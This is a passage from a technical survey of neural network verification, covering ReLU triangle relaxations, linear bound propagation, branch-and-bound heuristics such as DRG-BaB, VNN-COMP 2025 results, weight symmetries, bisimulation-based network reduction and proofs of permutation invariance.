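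The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is increasing, so on an interval [a, b] its value lies between σ(a) and σ(b). These limits define a box that contains the curve, and the simplified neuron may output any value in the box. On [0, 1], the box spans 0.5 to 0.731, a height of 0.231. Splitting the interval in half gives two boxes with heights of 0.122 and 0.109. Using narrower boxes after a spurious counterexample therefore reduces the error, but gives the solver more cases to check. With ten boxes per neuron, a network with 20 hidden neurons, the method's limit, has up to 10²⁰ combinations.

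### The triangle around a ReLU

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so it needs an approximation only where it bends. Let z be a neuron's input, y its output and [l, u] the range of z in the region. If the range lies on one side of zero, y is exactly z or exactly 0. If the neuron is unstable, so that l < 0 < u, three inequalities enclose the graph:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality sets an upper bound along the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the graph. The graph is convex, so it never rises above this line between those ends. Together the inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

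The gap between the upper line and the ReLU grows from 0 at z = l to its maximum of −lu/(u − l) at z = 0, and shrinks back to 0 at z = u. The maximum is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and about 0.01 for [−0.01, 1], so a neuron that is only just unstable adds very little error.

### How linear bounds pass through the layers

A linear program can compute the best bound that the triangles allow, but Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, note that this takes too much computation for large networks. Linear bound propagation is faster. It bounds each neuron's output with only two lines, the triangle's upper line and a lower line y = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Any such α gives a valid lower bound because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

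An upper bound on the output then takes four steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. The result is a weighted sum of the values one layer earlier. Repeat step 2 until only the network's inputs are left.
4. Set each input to the upper end of its range if its coefficient is positive, and to the lower end if it is negative.

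For a lower bound, the two lines change places in step 2, and so do the two ends in step 4.

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) illustrates the gain with a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, both between 0 and 1. The network adds two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y − x). Interval bounds give each neuron a maximum of 1, so the output bound is 2. With linear bounds, the first neuron is exactly x, since x is never negative. The second neuron's input ranges over [−1, 1], so its output is at most ½(y − x + 1). The sum is then at most ½(x + y + 1), which cannot exceed 1.5. This bound is tighter because it reflects the fact that raising x lowers the second neuron. The true maximum is 1, and the remaining error comes entirely from the triangle relaxation of the second neuron.

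### Why branch-and-bound is refinement

The verifier can now split the problem according to the sign of y − x. If y ≥ x, the second neuron equals y − x and the output is y. If y ≤ x, the second neuron is 0 and the output is x. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so one split completes the proof.

Branch-and-bound therefore follows the pattern of abstraction refinement. The triangles are the coarse model, and fixing a neuron's sign replaces its triangle with an exact straight piece in each of the two branches. The split can also narrow the ranges of other neurons. Once every unstable neuron in a branch has a fixed sign, the model of that branch is exact, so the verifier can either prove the branch safe or construct a counterexample. This makes the search complete, although it may need 2ᵏ branches for k unstable neurons.

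A split also excludes inputs, and the bounds should use that. Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on x − y in the branch where y ≥ x. The input ranges alone give a bound of 1. But y − x is never negative in this branch, so for any β ≥ 0 the sum (x − y) + β(y − x) is at least x − y, and an upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on x − y. With β = 1 the sum is 0, which is the correct maximum.

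The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these two parameters, the slopes α and the multipliers β. It adjusts them on a graphics processor (GPU) to make the bounds as tight as possible. All branches share one network and differ only in their neurons' ranges and signs, so the GPU can process thousands of branches at once.

Dividing the input ranges can be far less effective than fixing a neuron's sign. In Hjort and Rezine's example, repeatedly halving the range of x near x = 1 lowers the bound from 1.5 to 1.33, 1.2 and so on, but never to 1. The example is extreme because the threshold equals the true maximum; if the threshold were any higher, halving would eventually succeed. Their tool, DCut, instead cuts the input region along the line y = x. For a neuron in a later layer, the upper and lower linear bounds on its input usually differ, so the cut can leave a third part in which the neuron's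 sign is undetermined. On ACAS Xu, DCut needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input range at a time.

### Learning from closed branches and ordering the search

Zhou and colleagues found a way to use the proof of one branch in other branches. Suppose the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists in the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Let s₁ and s₃ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Every counterexample must then satisfy s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1. This linear inequality contains the same information as the conflicts that Elsaleh and colleagues store for later queries. In the relaxed problem, s₁ and s₃ can take fractional values, so the inequality can tighten the bounds in another branch before either neuron has a fixed sign there. The method also tries to drop neurons that the proof did not need from the inequality,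 which makes it stronger.

The order of the branches also matters, at least when the network is unsafe. If it is safe, the verifier has to close every branch, whatever the order. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABONN, which first explores branches that look likely to contain a real counterexample. Its estimate of that likelihood rises with the size of the apparent violation and with the number of neurons already split, since a violation that persists after many splits is less likely to be an artifact of the triangles. At best, ABONN was 15.2 times faster than its baselines on MNIST and 24.7 times faster on CIFAR-10.

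### Choosing the neuron to split with a counterexample

The choice of neurons to split affects the size of the search tree whether or not the network is safe. BaBSR, a standard rule, estimates how much each split would improve the bound. FSB tries promising splits and compares the results, which takes longer per decision. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) argues that such rules neglect the most useful information, the input at which the proof failed. Its method, DRG-BaB, adds this information to α,β-CROWN.

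Let m(x) be the margin that must stay positive, such as the correct label's score minus a rival's. Linear bound propagation produces a lower bound m(x) ≥ w·x + b. If this bound can fall to zero or below, DRG-BaB proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the input x* at which w·x + b is smallest. Each coordinate is the lower end of its range if its entry in w is positive or zero, and the upper end if the entry is negative.
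2. It runs the original network on x*. If m(x*) ≤ 0, the counterexample is real and the search ends.
3. Otherwise x* is spurious, and every unstable neuron gets a score: score = |A| · (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.
4. It splits the neuron with the highest score.

Here A is the neuron's coefficient in the linear lower bound on m, and z* is the neuron's input at x*. The first factor measures how strongly the neuron affects the bound, and the second measures the triangle's error at the counterexample. This score accounts for the neuron's effect on the output, unlike CEGAR-NN's score for merged neurons.

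Li and colleagues count only negative coefficients in the score so that splits target errors that only a split can remove. In a lower bound on m, a neuron with a negative coefficient contributes through its upper line, which l and u determine completely. A neuron with a positive coefficient contributes through its lower line, and α,β-CROWN can already reduce the resulting error by adjusting α.

Finding x* takes almost no extra time because computing the bounds already produces w. A linear program could find a better minimum of the relaxed margin, but it would run on the CPU and stall the GPU. Step 1 considers the whole input box, so in later branches x* may violate the signs already fixed. It may then point to an error that doesn't matter in that branch, which can lead to a poor choice of neuron but not to a false proof.

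Li and colleagues illustrate the score with two neurons that have equal influence on the output:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the input | [−2, 18] | [−4, 4] |
| Upper line | 0.9z + 1.8 | 0.5z + 2 |
| Input at x* | 8 | 0 |
| Upper line at x* | 9 | 2 |
| ReLU at x* | 8 | 0 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 |

A rule that prefers wide ranges would split A, but B contributes twice as much error at the counterexample, so DRG-BaB splits B. (The paper gives both neurons an output weight of +1. Under the score's definition their coefficients would have to be negative, or both scores would be zero.)

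The example shows why width is a poor guide, but not that the counterexample is necessary, because comparing the maximum gaps would also have picked B. Neuron A's gap is largest at z = 0, where it is 1.8, while B's reaches 2.

### How much the counterexample helps

Li and colleagues tested the three rules inside α,β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network.

| Network | Rule | Mean branches | Median branches | Mean time | Median time |
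|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 | 1 | 9.80 s | 8.12 s |
| | DRG-BaB | 8 | 0 | 7.07 s | 7.04 s |
| | FSB | 6 | 0 | 10.27 s | 10.29 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | BaBSR | 63,474 | 52 | 40.66 s | 3.93 s |
| | DRG-BaB | 48,757 | 50 | 29.37 s | 3.61 s |
| | FSB | 34,936 | 32 | 26.11 s | 4.37 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 | 5 | 25.18 s | 4.39 s |
| | DRG-BaB | 52,884 | 4 | 30.90 s | 3.04 s |
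| | FSB | 19,768 | 3 | 19.61 s | 3.43 s |

On Deep, DRG-BaB reduced the mean number of branches by a factor of about 200, but the mean time by only 28%. BaBSR's median there is a single branch, so a few hard queries account for its high mean. On Wide, DRG-BaB was faster than BaBSR on the typical query but slower on average, because it needed far larger trees on a few queries. Most MNIST queries needed no splitting under any rule.

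The paper treats FSB as a reference point rather than a competitor, but FSB had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks and the lowest mean time on all but Deep. DRG-BaB had a lower median time than FSB on all four, so it seems to suit easy queries better than hard ones.

An ablation replaced one part of the score at a time:

| Score | Deep: mean branches | Deep: mean time | Wide: mean branches | Wide: mean time |
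|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DRG-BaB score | 8 | 7.1 s | 52,884 | 30.9 s |
| Gap at the center of the domain instead of x* | 11 | 7.5 s | 79,847 | 45.1 s |
| Upper line's intercept instead of the gap at x* | 11,385 | 14.9 s | 96,097 | 55.2 s |
| Gradient of the original network instead of A | 310,939 | 212.1 s | 695,209 | 398.0 s |

The coefficient A matters most. The ordinary gradient is zero for any neuron that is inactive at x*, even if its triangle has a large error there, so that variant misses important neurons. The counterexample matters less. On Deep, measuring the gap at the center works almost as well, while on Wide, using the counterexample reduces the number of branches by about a third. The intercept, which is the largest gap each triangle can have, gives poor results, so the shortcut that works in the two-neuron example fails in practice.

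Ignoring the lower line's error also reduced branching considerably. Li and colleagues compared the score with a version that counts both errors. On the queries that both versions solved, the mean number of branches fell from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. The overall mean on Base was far higher than 578, at 48,757, which suggests that it mostly reflects the hardest queries.

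Demarchi and Guidotti found no benefit from spurious counterexamples and suspected this was because their scores ignored a neuron's effect on later layers. The coefficient A includes this effect, so DRG-BaB's results are consistent with their explanation.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and passes its hidden neurons' values to the next step. A verifier can treat the steps as successive layers, but the relaxation error from the first step then passes through all the others. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) therefore try to split influential neurons in early steps.

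The method first computes linear bounds for the whole sequence. If the proof fails, it collects the hidden neurons whose input ranges contain zero and ranks them by SHAP values, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the correct label's score. It then splits the top five in order of time step, recomputing the ranges in all later steps after each split.

In an example with two steps, one unstable neuron in the first step has the range [−0.04, 0.09] and one in the second has [−0.02, 0.05]. The correct label's score is at least 0.18, but a rival's could be as high as 0.21, so the proof fails. The method then splits the first neuron. In the positive branch, the correct label's score is at least 0.23 and the rivals' scores are at most 0.19. In the negative branch, these bounds are 0.27 and 0.17. The correct label wins in both branches, so the second neuron doesn't need to be split.

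Splitting a tanh or sigmoid neuron makes its bounds tighter but not exact, and zero isn't always the best place to split. Lin and Hong describe a rule that picks the split point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines. They used it for LSTMs, recurrent networks that control their memory with sigmoid and tanh gates. The method is sound but not complete, because some error remains after every split and it limits the number of splits.

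The tests used 50 sequences per configuration. Lin and Hong increased the perturbation radius in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds alone failed, then tried refinement at that radius. The table gives the number of successful proofs for CIFAR-10 images reshaped into sequences, on networks with 64 hidden neurons. In all these configurations, the linear bounds eventually failed on all 50 sequences.

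| Steps in the sequence | ReLU: proofs recovered | tanh: proofs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

The benefit shrinks for longer sequences because the same few splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error. Small LSTMs on MNIST followed a similar pattern. With eight hidden neurons, refinement recovered 38 of 49 failed proofs at two steps but only 15 of 50 at seven.

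A recovered proof may reflect an increase of only 0.001 in the certified radius, so the number of recovered proofs is a poor measure of how much robustness the method can add. Lin and Hong also did not compare SHAP with a simpler ranking, so it is unclear how much the choice of neurons contributed.

### What the leading verifiers use

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares tools each year on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, and the best tool on each of the 16 regular benchmarks scored 100. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

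| Tool | Main technique | Score | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch-and-bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | conflict learning with relaxed activations | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | convex sets with branch-and-bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| CORA | convex sets with input and neuron splits | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| NNV | convex sets, from coarse to exact | 796.4 | 1,101 |
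| nnenum | convex sets at several levels of precision | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | sampling, without a proof of safety | 593.3 | 1,439 |

The first six tools approximate the values that neurons can take, and none of the teams mentions merging neurons in its description. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on GPUs. Wyllie (2024) reports in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* that the team behind α,β-CROWN had won four years in a row by 2024, so its 2025 win was its fifth. VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

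The competition also uses larger networks than structural abstraction has handled. The largest network in ARVerifier's tests had 1,536 hidden neurons, or about half a million parameters if its layers were equally wide. The competition's networks for CIFAR-100, a set of color photographs in 100 classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The difference in neurons is probably even larger, because these networks are convolutional and reuse their weights across the image. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that plain linear bounds can verify. Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN with their added inequalities from closed branches solved more of the benchmark's queries than other leading tools.

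The competition's largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but its inclusion doesn't show that the tools could prove much about it. Its queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The ACAS Xu benchmark, which uses small networks, allows 116 seconds per query, whereas the first tests of CEGAR-NN allowed 20 hours.

These results favor relaxing activations, but the two forms of abstraction can be combined. ARVerifier reduced α,β-CROWN's total time by about 12% by merging neurons first. Network size is only a rough measure of difficulty. Relusplitter, another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites networks so that stable neurons become unstable. The rewritten network computes the same function, but its properties are harder to prove.

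## Symmetries of the weights and when a solver can use them

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks in this way to make them harder to verify, and other rewritings could make them easier. The neurons in every ReLU layer can be reordered or rescaled without changing the function. Whether these symmetries save a solver work depends on whether the weights are given or the solver has to find them.

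### Reordering and rescaling

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A hidden layer of m neurons therefore has m! equivalent versions. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so reordering alone gives (50!)⁶ equivalent networks, a number with 387 digits.

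Rescaling relies on the fact that ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for every c > 0. For a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v,

v · ReLU(w·x + b) = (v/c) · ReLU(cw·x + cb)

so multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by c and dividing every outgoing weight by c changes nothing. This fails for negative c, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). For tanh, the sign can flip, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), but no other rescaling works.

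Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* that an invertible linear map can be moved from one side of a ReLU layer to the other only if it combines a reordering with positive rescaling. They cite proofs that some architectures, such as ReLU networks with one input and layers that never get narrower, have no other kinds of symmetry, but leave the general case open. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that larger architectures inherit the symmetries of their parts. For example, the attention heads in a transformer layer can be reordered in the same way as neurons.

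### When the weights are fixed

In a verification query, the weights are constants, and the unknowns are the input and the neuron values that follow from it. Reordering the neurons of y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), the example from the start, gives y = 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x). The reordered network still has four cases of active and inactive neurons, and its counterexamples are the same values of x. The exchange therefore produces no second solution that a solver could skip, unlike exchanging two golfers in the tournament puzzle, which turned one schedule into another.

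Adding an ordering constraint anyway can hide a fault. On the region −3 ≤ x ≤ 3, the output exceeds 4 for every x below −2. The constraint ReLU(x) ≥ ReLU(−x) excludes all negative inputs, which leaves a maximum output of 3, so a solver would report an unsafe network as safe.

Rescaling removes no cases either, because it never changes the sign of a neuron's input, so an unstable neuron stays unstable. The triangle around its ReLU scales by the same factor c, but the outgoing weight cancels the scaling, so linear bounds on the output stay the same.

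The exception is a reordering that maps the weights onto themselves. If it leaves the inputs in place, each neuron in the first hidden layer moves to a position with the same incoming weights and bias, so the neurons that trade places compute the same value. The same is then true of each later layer in turn. Such a reordering only exchanges duplicate neurons, which a verifier can merge. Other reorderings map the weights onto themselves only when the inputs move too. In |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for example, the two neurons trade places when x becomes −x. The network then has a symmetry of its inputs, which calls for other methods.

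### When the weights are unknown

Training can also be an exact search for the weights that make the fewest errors on a set of examples, with a proof that no others do better. Because the solver chooses the weights, every solution has up to m! copies for each hidden layer of m neurons. To prove that a solution is optimal, the solver has to rule out every better candidate and all its copies.

Ordering constraints remove copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons. For instance, the solver can require b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₘ for the biases of each hidden layer. No function is lost, because sorting the neurons in each layer by bias doesn't change what the network computes. However, two constraints that are valid alone can together exclude every copy of a network. If one neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 5, and the other has 2 and 3, no order sorts both the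 incoming and the outgoing weights.

The savings are easy to count in binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs can only be −1 or 1. If each hidden neuron has three inputs that are −1 or 1, one outgoing weight and no bias, its four weights have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. If we number these settings and require that the numbers never decrease from one neuron to the next, exactly one order of the neurons remains. Reversing the signs of all four weights also leaves a neuron's contribution unchanged, so the solver can fix the outgoing weight at 1 and consider only eight settings per neuron.

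| Hidden neurons | All assignments | Sorted | Sorted, outgoing weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,876 | 330 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 3,268,760 | 19,448 |

These candidate counts are a poor guide to running time, because a good solver discards most candidates without checking them individually.

There is less experimental evidence. *Training Binarized Neural Networks* (Toro Icarte et al., 2019) used mixed-integer programming and constraint programming to find the weights of binarized networks. *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming* (2020) found that using a single model was feasible only for networks with one hidden layer and relatively few neurons. It lists symmetry breaking as future work, so its results don't measure the effect. ZIB's project *Globally Optimal Neural Network Training* (March 2021 to February 2022) planned to use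 symmetry to reduce computation, but its project page gives no results. The case for ordering constraints in exact training therefore rests mostly on counting arguments and on experience with other integer programs.

That experience does suggest that symmetry is worth handling. *Detecting and Handling Reflection Symmetries in Mixed-Integer (Nonlinear) Programming* (Hojny, 2024) notes that unhandled symmetries slow down branch-and-bound, and that solvers mostly detect only permutation symmetries automatically. A solver may therefore find the reorderings of a layer on its own, which would make adding constraints by hand less useful. Rescaling is not a permutation, so the modeler has to handle it, for example by allowing only −1, 0 and 1 as outgoing weights in a network with one output. Hojny's method detects reflections, which should include the sign flips of tanh and binarized neurons.

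The benefit is less clear for heuristic training, which looks for one good set of weights without proving anything about the rest. Urfalioglu (2011), in *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution*, studied training by evolutionary search, where a tanh layer with N neurons has 2ᴺ · N! copies of every solution. Earlier reports had disagreed on whether symmetry breaking helped, and a fixed rule for choosing the copy helped on some problems and failed on others. A search that needs only one good solution can settle for any copy of it, which makes these mixed results less surprising. Gradient training also settles for any copy, and Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, point out that independent training runs end up at different ones.

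Symmetry can also arise when the solver's unknowns are a network's input rather than its weights. *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* keeps the weights of a trained network fixed and has the solver design the input graph. Numbering the nodes of one graph in different ways creates equivalent copies of it, and ordering constraints on the numbering remove these copies.

### Merging duplicates without error

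A verifier with fixed weights can still gain from neurons that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons read the inputs x₁ and x₂ with incoming weights (2, −4) and (1, −2), have no bias, and feed the same neuron with outgoing weights 3 and 5. Rescaling the first by ½ turns its incoming weights into (1, −2) and its outgoing weight into 6. The neurons are now identical, so one neuron with incoming weights (1, −2) and outgoing weight 6 + 5 = 11 replaces both:

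3·ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂) + 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) = 11·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

The two sides are equal for every input, so a proof or a counterexample carries over in both directions and no refinement is necessary. If the neurons had biases, the biases would also have to be in the ratio 2 to 1. With several outgoing edges, the same calculation applies to each edge. The outgoing weights can have opposite signs, and if they were 3 and −6, the two neurons' contributions would cancel and both neurons could be removed.

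This also shows that rescaling can help methods that merge neurons inexactly. If both neurons are inc, the one-sided merge rule gives 8·ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the original pair contributes 0, but the merged neuron contributes 8. Rescaling first makes the same rule exact. So rescaling leaves linear bounds unchanged, but it can affect methods that compare or combine weights directly.

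Duplicate neurons matter less when the solver detects the connection between them. The two neurons above are always active together, so fixing the state of one in a linear program that contains both also determines the state of the other. Simple interval bounds treat the two neurons separately, so a verifier that relies on such bounds might split both.

### Bisimulation

Merging neurons in one layer can create duplicates in the next. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a systematic way to find them all. The term bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where it describes two systems that can match each other step by step.

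For a network, a bisimulation divides each layer into groups. Two neurons may share a group if they have:

- the same activation function
- the same bias
- the same total incoming weight from every group in the previous layer

The third condition is weaker than having the same incoming weights. In Prabhakar's example, two neurons in the first hidden layer form a group. One neuron in the second layer receives weights 1 and 3 from them, and another receives 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so the two second-layer neurons can also form a group, and a single edge of weight 4 connects the merged neurons.

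The proof goes layer by layer. If the neurons in a group all have the same value t, the first neuron above receives 1t + 3t and the second receives 2t + 2t, both 4t. With equal biases and activation functions, their outputs are equal, and the argument repeats in the next layer. It starts at the inputs, which either stay in separate groups or must have equal values within each group. The proof does not rely on ReLU. The outgoing weights need not match, because the reduced network adds them up.

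The definition does not cover rescaling. The neurons with weights (2, −4) and (1, −2) have different totals, so someone has to rescale one of them before looking for a bisimulation.

Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest network that a bisimulation can produce. It starts with all the neurons of each hidden layer in one group, separates those with different activation functions or biases, then keeps splitting any group whose members receive different total weights from some group in the previous layer. Every bisimulation requires these splits, so every other bisimulation is at least as fine as the final grouping. Each round takes time proportional to m + n log n for n neurons and m edges, and the number of rounds is at most the number of neurons in the reduced network.

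### Allowing small differences

Prabhakar notes that many networks allow little exact reduction, so the paper also defines a δ-bisimulation, which lets the biases and the totals within a group differ by up to δ. The reduced network takes its weights from one member of each group.

A best grouping may no longer exist, because closeness is not transitive. With δ = 0.2, neurons with incoming weights 0.8 and 1.0 can share a group, and so can neurons with 1.0 and 1.2, but all three can't, because 0.8 and 1.2 differ by 0.4.

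The reduced network only approximates the original, so a proof needs a bound on the difference. For a ReLU network with k layers after the input, the bound is

b · ((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1), with a = |S| · ‖W‖ and b = (|P| · M + 1) · δ

Here |S| is the largest number of neurons in a layer, ‖W‖ the largest absolute weight, |P| the largest number of groups in a layer, and M a limit on the size of the values that the neurons can take. (The paper prints (2/a)ᵏ, but the recursion in its proof gives (2a)ᵏ.)

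A second problem with the published bound is that it ignores the biases, because it calculates M as a constant times the size of the input. A neuron with a bias of 100 outputs 100 even if every input is zero, and a small difference in the weights that multiply this value causes an error that the formula leaves out. Using interval bounds on the neurons' values for M would fix this.

Even a corrected bound is too loose for deep networks. With six hidden layers of 50 neurons and a largest weight of 0.5, a is 25 and k is 7, so the bound is at least 16 billion times δ. It is this large because it uses the network's largest weight for every edge. Passing the errors through the actual weights layer by layer, as other reduction methods do, gives a much smaller bound.

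### Lifting in networks that share weights

Some networks contain duplicates by design because they use the same weights in many places. A graph neural network computes a value for each node of a graph from the node itself and its neighbors, using the same weights for every node. *Lossless Compression of Structured Convolutional Models via Lifting* (Sourek, Zelezny and Kuzelka, 2020) uses methane as an example. Its four hydrogen atoms have the same features and the same single neighbor, a carbon atom, so the network performs four identical calculations for them in every layer. Lifting, an idea from probabilistic models, performs the calculation once per layer and counts the result four times.

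Sourek and colleagues call two steps of the calculation equivalent if they give the same value for every choice of weights. They look for equivalent steps in two ways. The first runs the network with random weights and merges all steps that give the same numbers, which is fast but could merge steps that aren't equivalent. The second takes these matches as candidates, works upward from the inputs, and merges two steps only if they apply the same function to the same earlier results with the same weights. This check is exact because the method has already merged any equivalent earlier results. Both methods take time proportional to the size of the calculation.

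The random test can wrongly match two different ReLU neurons, since both can output zero for the sampled weights. Sourek and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee unlikely for ReLU networks. In their experiments, which used sigmoid functions in this test, one set of random weights avoided all false matches if the comparison used 12 significant digits. Four digits were enough when each step produced a list of three numbers.

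The method sped up training on molecules by a factor of about 10 for networks whose steps produce single numbers, and by about 3 for those whose steps produce lists. The gain was smallest for a network type designed to tell different graph structures apart, which took 1.41 seconds instead of 2.84 for an epoch over some 3,000 molecules. Building and compressing the calculations before training took 75 seconds, which the faster epochs make up for within 53 epochs. Accuracy stayed the same within the variation between runs. The gains were larger on molecules than on knowledge graphs, as one would expect from the molecules' regular structure.

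These results are about training speed and do not carry over directly to verification. The four hydrogen atoms give identical values because their features are identical. If a query lets each atom's features vary separately, the calculations can differ and merging them would be unsound. Lifting remains valid if the input condition P forces the features to be equal, or for parts of the input that P fixes.

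### How often trained networks contain duplicates

Exact duplicates should be rare in an ordinary fully connected network. Training starts from random weights, and two neurons would become duplicates only if all their incoming weights and biases matched exactly, up to a common factor. This is consistent with Prabhakar's remark that exact reduction is limited, although the paper has no experiments.

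However, training does push neurons toward each other. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) argues that permutation symmetry tends to make neurons identical, particularly with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. For example, if only the sum of two weights matters and it has to be 4, the weights 3 and 1 incur a penalty of 3² + 1² = 10, while 2 and 2 incur only 8. In a ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, neurons formed blocks with similar activation patterns. Similar neurons are good candidates for merging with an error bound, but a verifier can't treat them as equal.

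Chau and colleagues had to allow for such differences when they implemented δ-bisimulation to compare it with LiNNA. They measured the distance between two neurons as the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights or biases, and grouped the neurons by hierarchical clustering.

Exact duplicates appear when a tool creates them, as CEGAR-NN's rewriting does, but merging those would only restore the original network. Removing neurons that are inactive on the whole region, as Ladner and Althoff did for ReLU networks, is probably a better way in practice to shrink a network without changing its output on that region.

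Neurons can also share part of their weights. A binarized neuron's weights are all −1 or 1, so two neurons often have the same weights on a large subset of their inputs. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) computes these shared partial sums once and reuses them in the formula for a SAT solver. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 neurons, a query that had exceeded the 90-minute time limit took under 11 minutes with factoring. On a traffic-sign network with layers of 500 neurons, three queries that had each taken 10 to 11 minutes took 4 to 5. With layers of 1,000, the solver ran out of memory on four queries without factoring but solved each in less than 10 minutes with it. The solver found a satisfying input in all eight queries, so the times show how factoring speeds up the search for an example, which is usually easier than proving that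 none exists.

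## Proving that a trained network treats symmetric inputs alike

A verifier can check one input in place of its symmetric copies only if the network treats them all alike, and a symmetry in the task doesn't guarantee this. Whether two aircraft will collide doesn't depend on which is listed first, but a network trained on examples may still produce different outputs for the two orders.

### Built-in and learned symmetry

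Some architectures are symmetric whatever their weights. A set network applies one function φ to every input, adds up the results and applies a second function ρ to the sum:

N(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ))

The sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network is invariant under every reordering, as *Universal approximations of permutation invariant/equivariant functions by deep neural networks* (2019) explains. Similarly, in equivariant graph networks, which *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) mentions for their use on molecules, renumbering the nodes only renumbers the values that the network computes for them. These designs need no proof of symmetry beyond a check that the code implements them correctly.

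Most off-the-shelf networks are not equivariant, according to *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (2024). One remedy it discusses is to average a network over the group of symmetries. If s swaps two aircraft, then ½(N(x) + N(sx)) is exactly invariant, because the swap just exchanges the two terms. However, the average contains one copy of N for every symmetry, so a single swap requires two copies and all reorderings of ten inputs require 3,628,800.

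Developers can also train a network on symmetric copies of their data and hope that it learns the symmetry. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that this works for the mean of an ensemble of networks, under conditions on the architecture and the starting weights. A single member may still deviate from the mean, so relying on its symmetry requires a proof for that network.

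### A query on two copies

An ordinary verification query can prove that a trained network N treats symmetric inputs alike. Let σ be the symmetry and δ the largest output difference the user will accept. The verifier builds a larger network that feeds x to one copy of N and σx to another, then subtracts the outputs. P describes the input region, and Q is the condition |N(x) − N(σx)| > δ. If the query is unsatisfiable, N is symmetric under σ up to δ on the whole region. If it is satisfiable, the verifier returns an input x for which N(x) and N(σx) differ by more than δ.

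*Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs* (Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas, 2022) uses a more general form that also covers equivariance, with one permutation for the inputs and another for the outputs. Its example of invariance is a network that takes the four hands in a game of bridge and decides which team can bid game. Swapping two partners' hands should not change the decision, but swapping two opponents' hands may.

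Two copies have twice as many neurons, so the largest possible number of cases is squared. With 20 unstable neurons in each copy, it rises from about a million to about a trillion. Relaxations also lose track of how the copies are related. Take the network

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. It computes |x₁ − x₂|, so swapping the inputs changes nothing. But a verifier that puts a separate triangle around each of the four ReLUs in the two copies can only prove that the outputs differ by at most 1. It has to split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ to find that the difference is zero.

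### Checking only the generators

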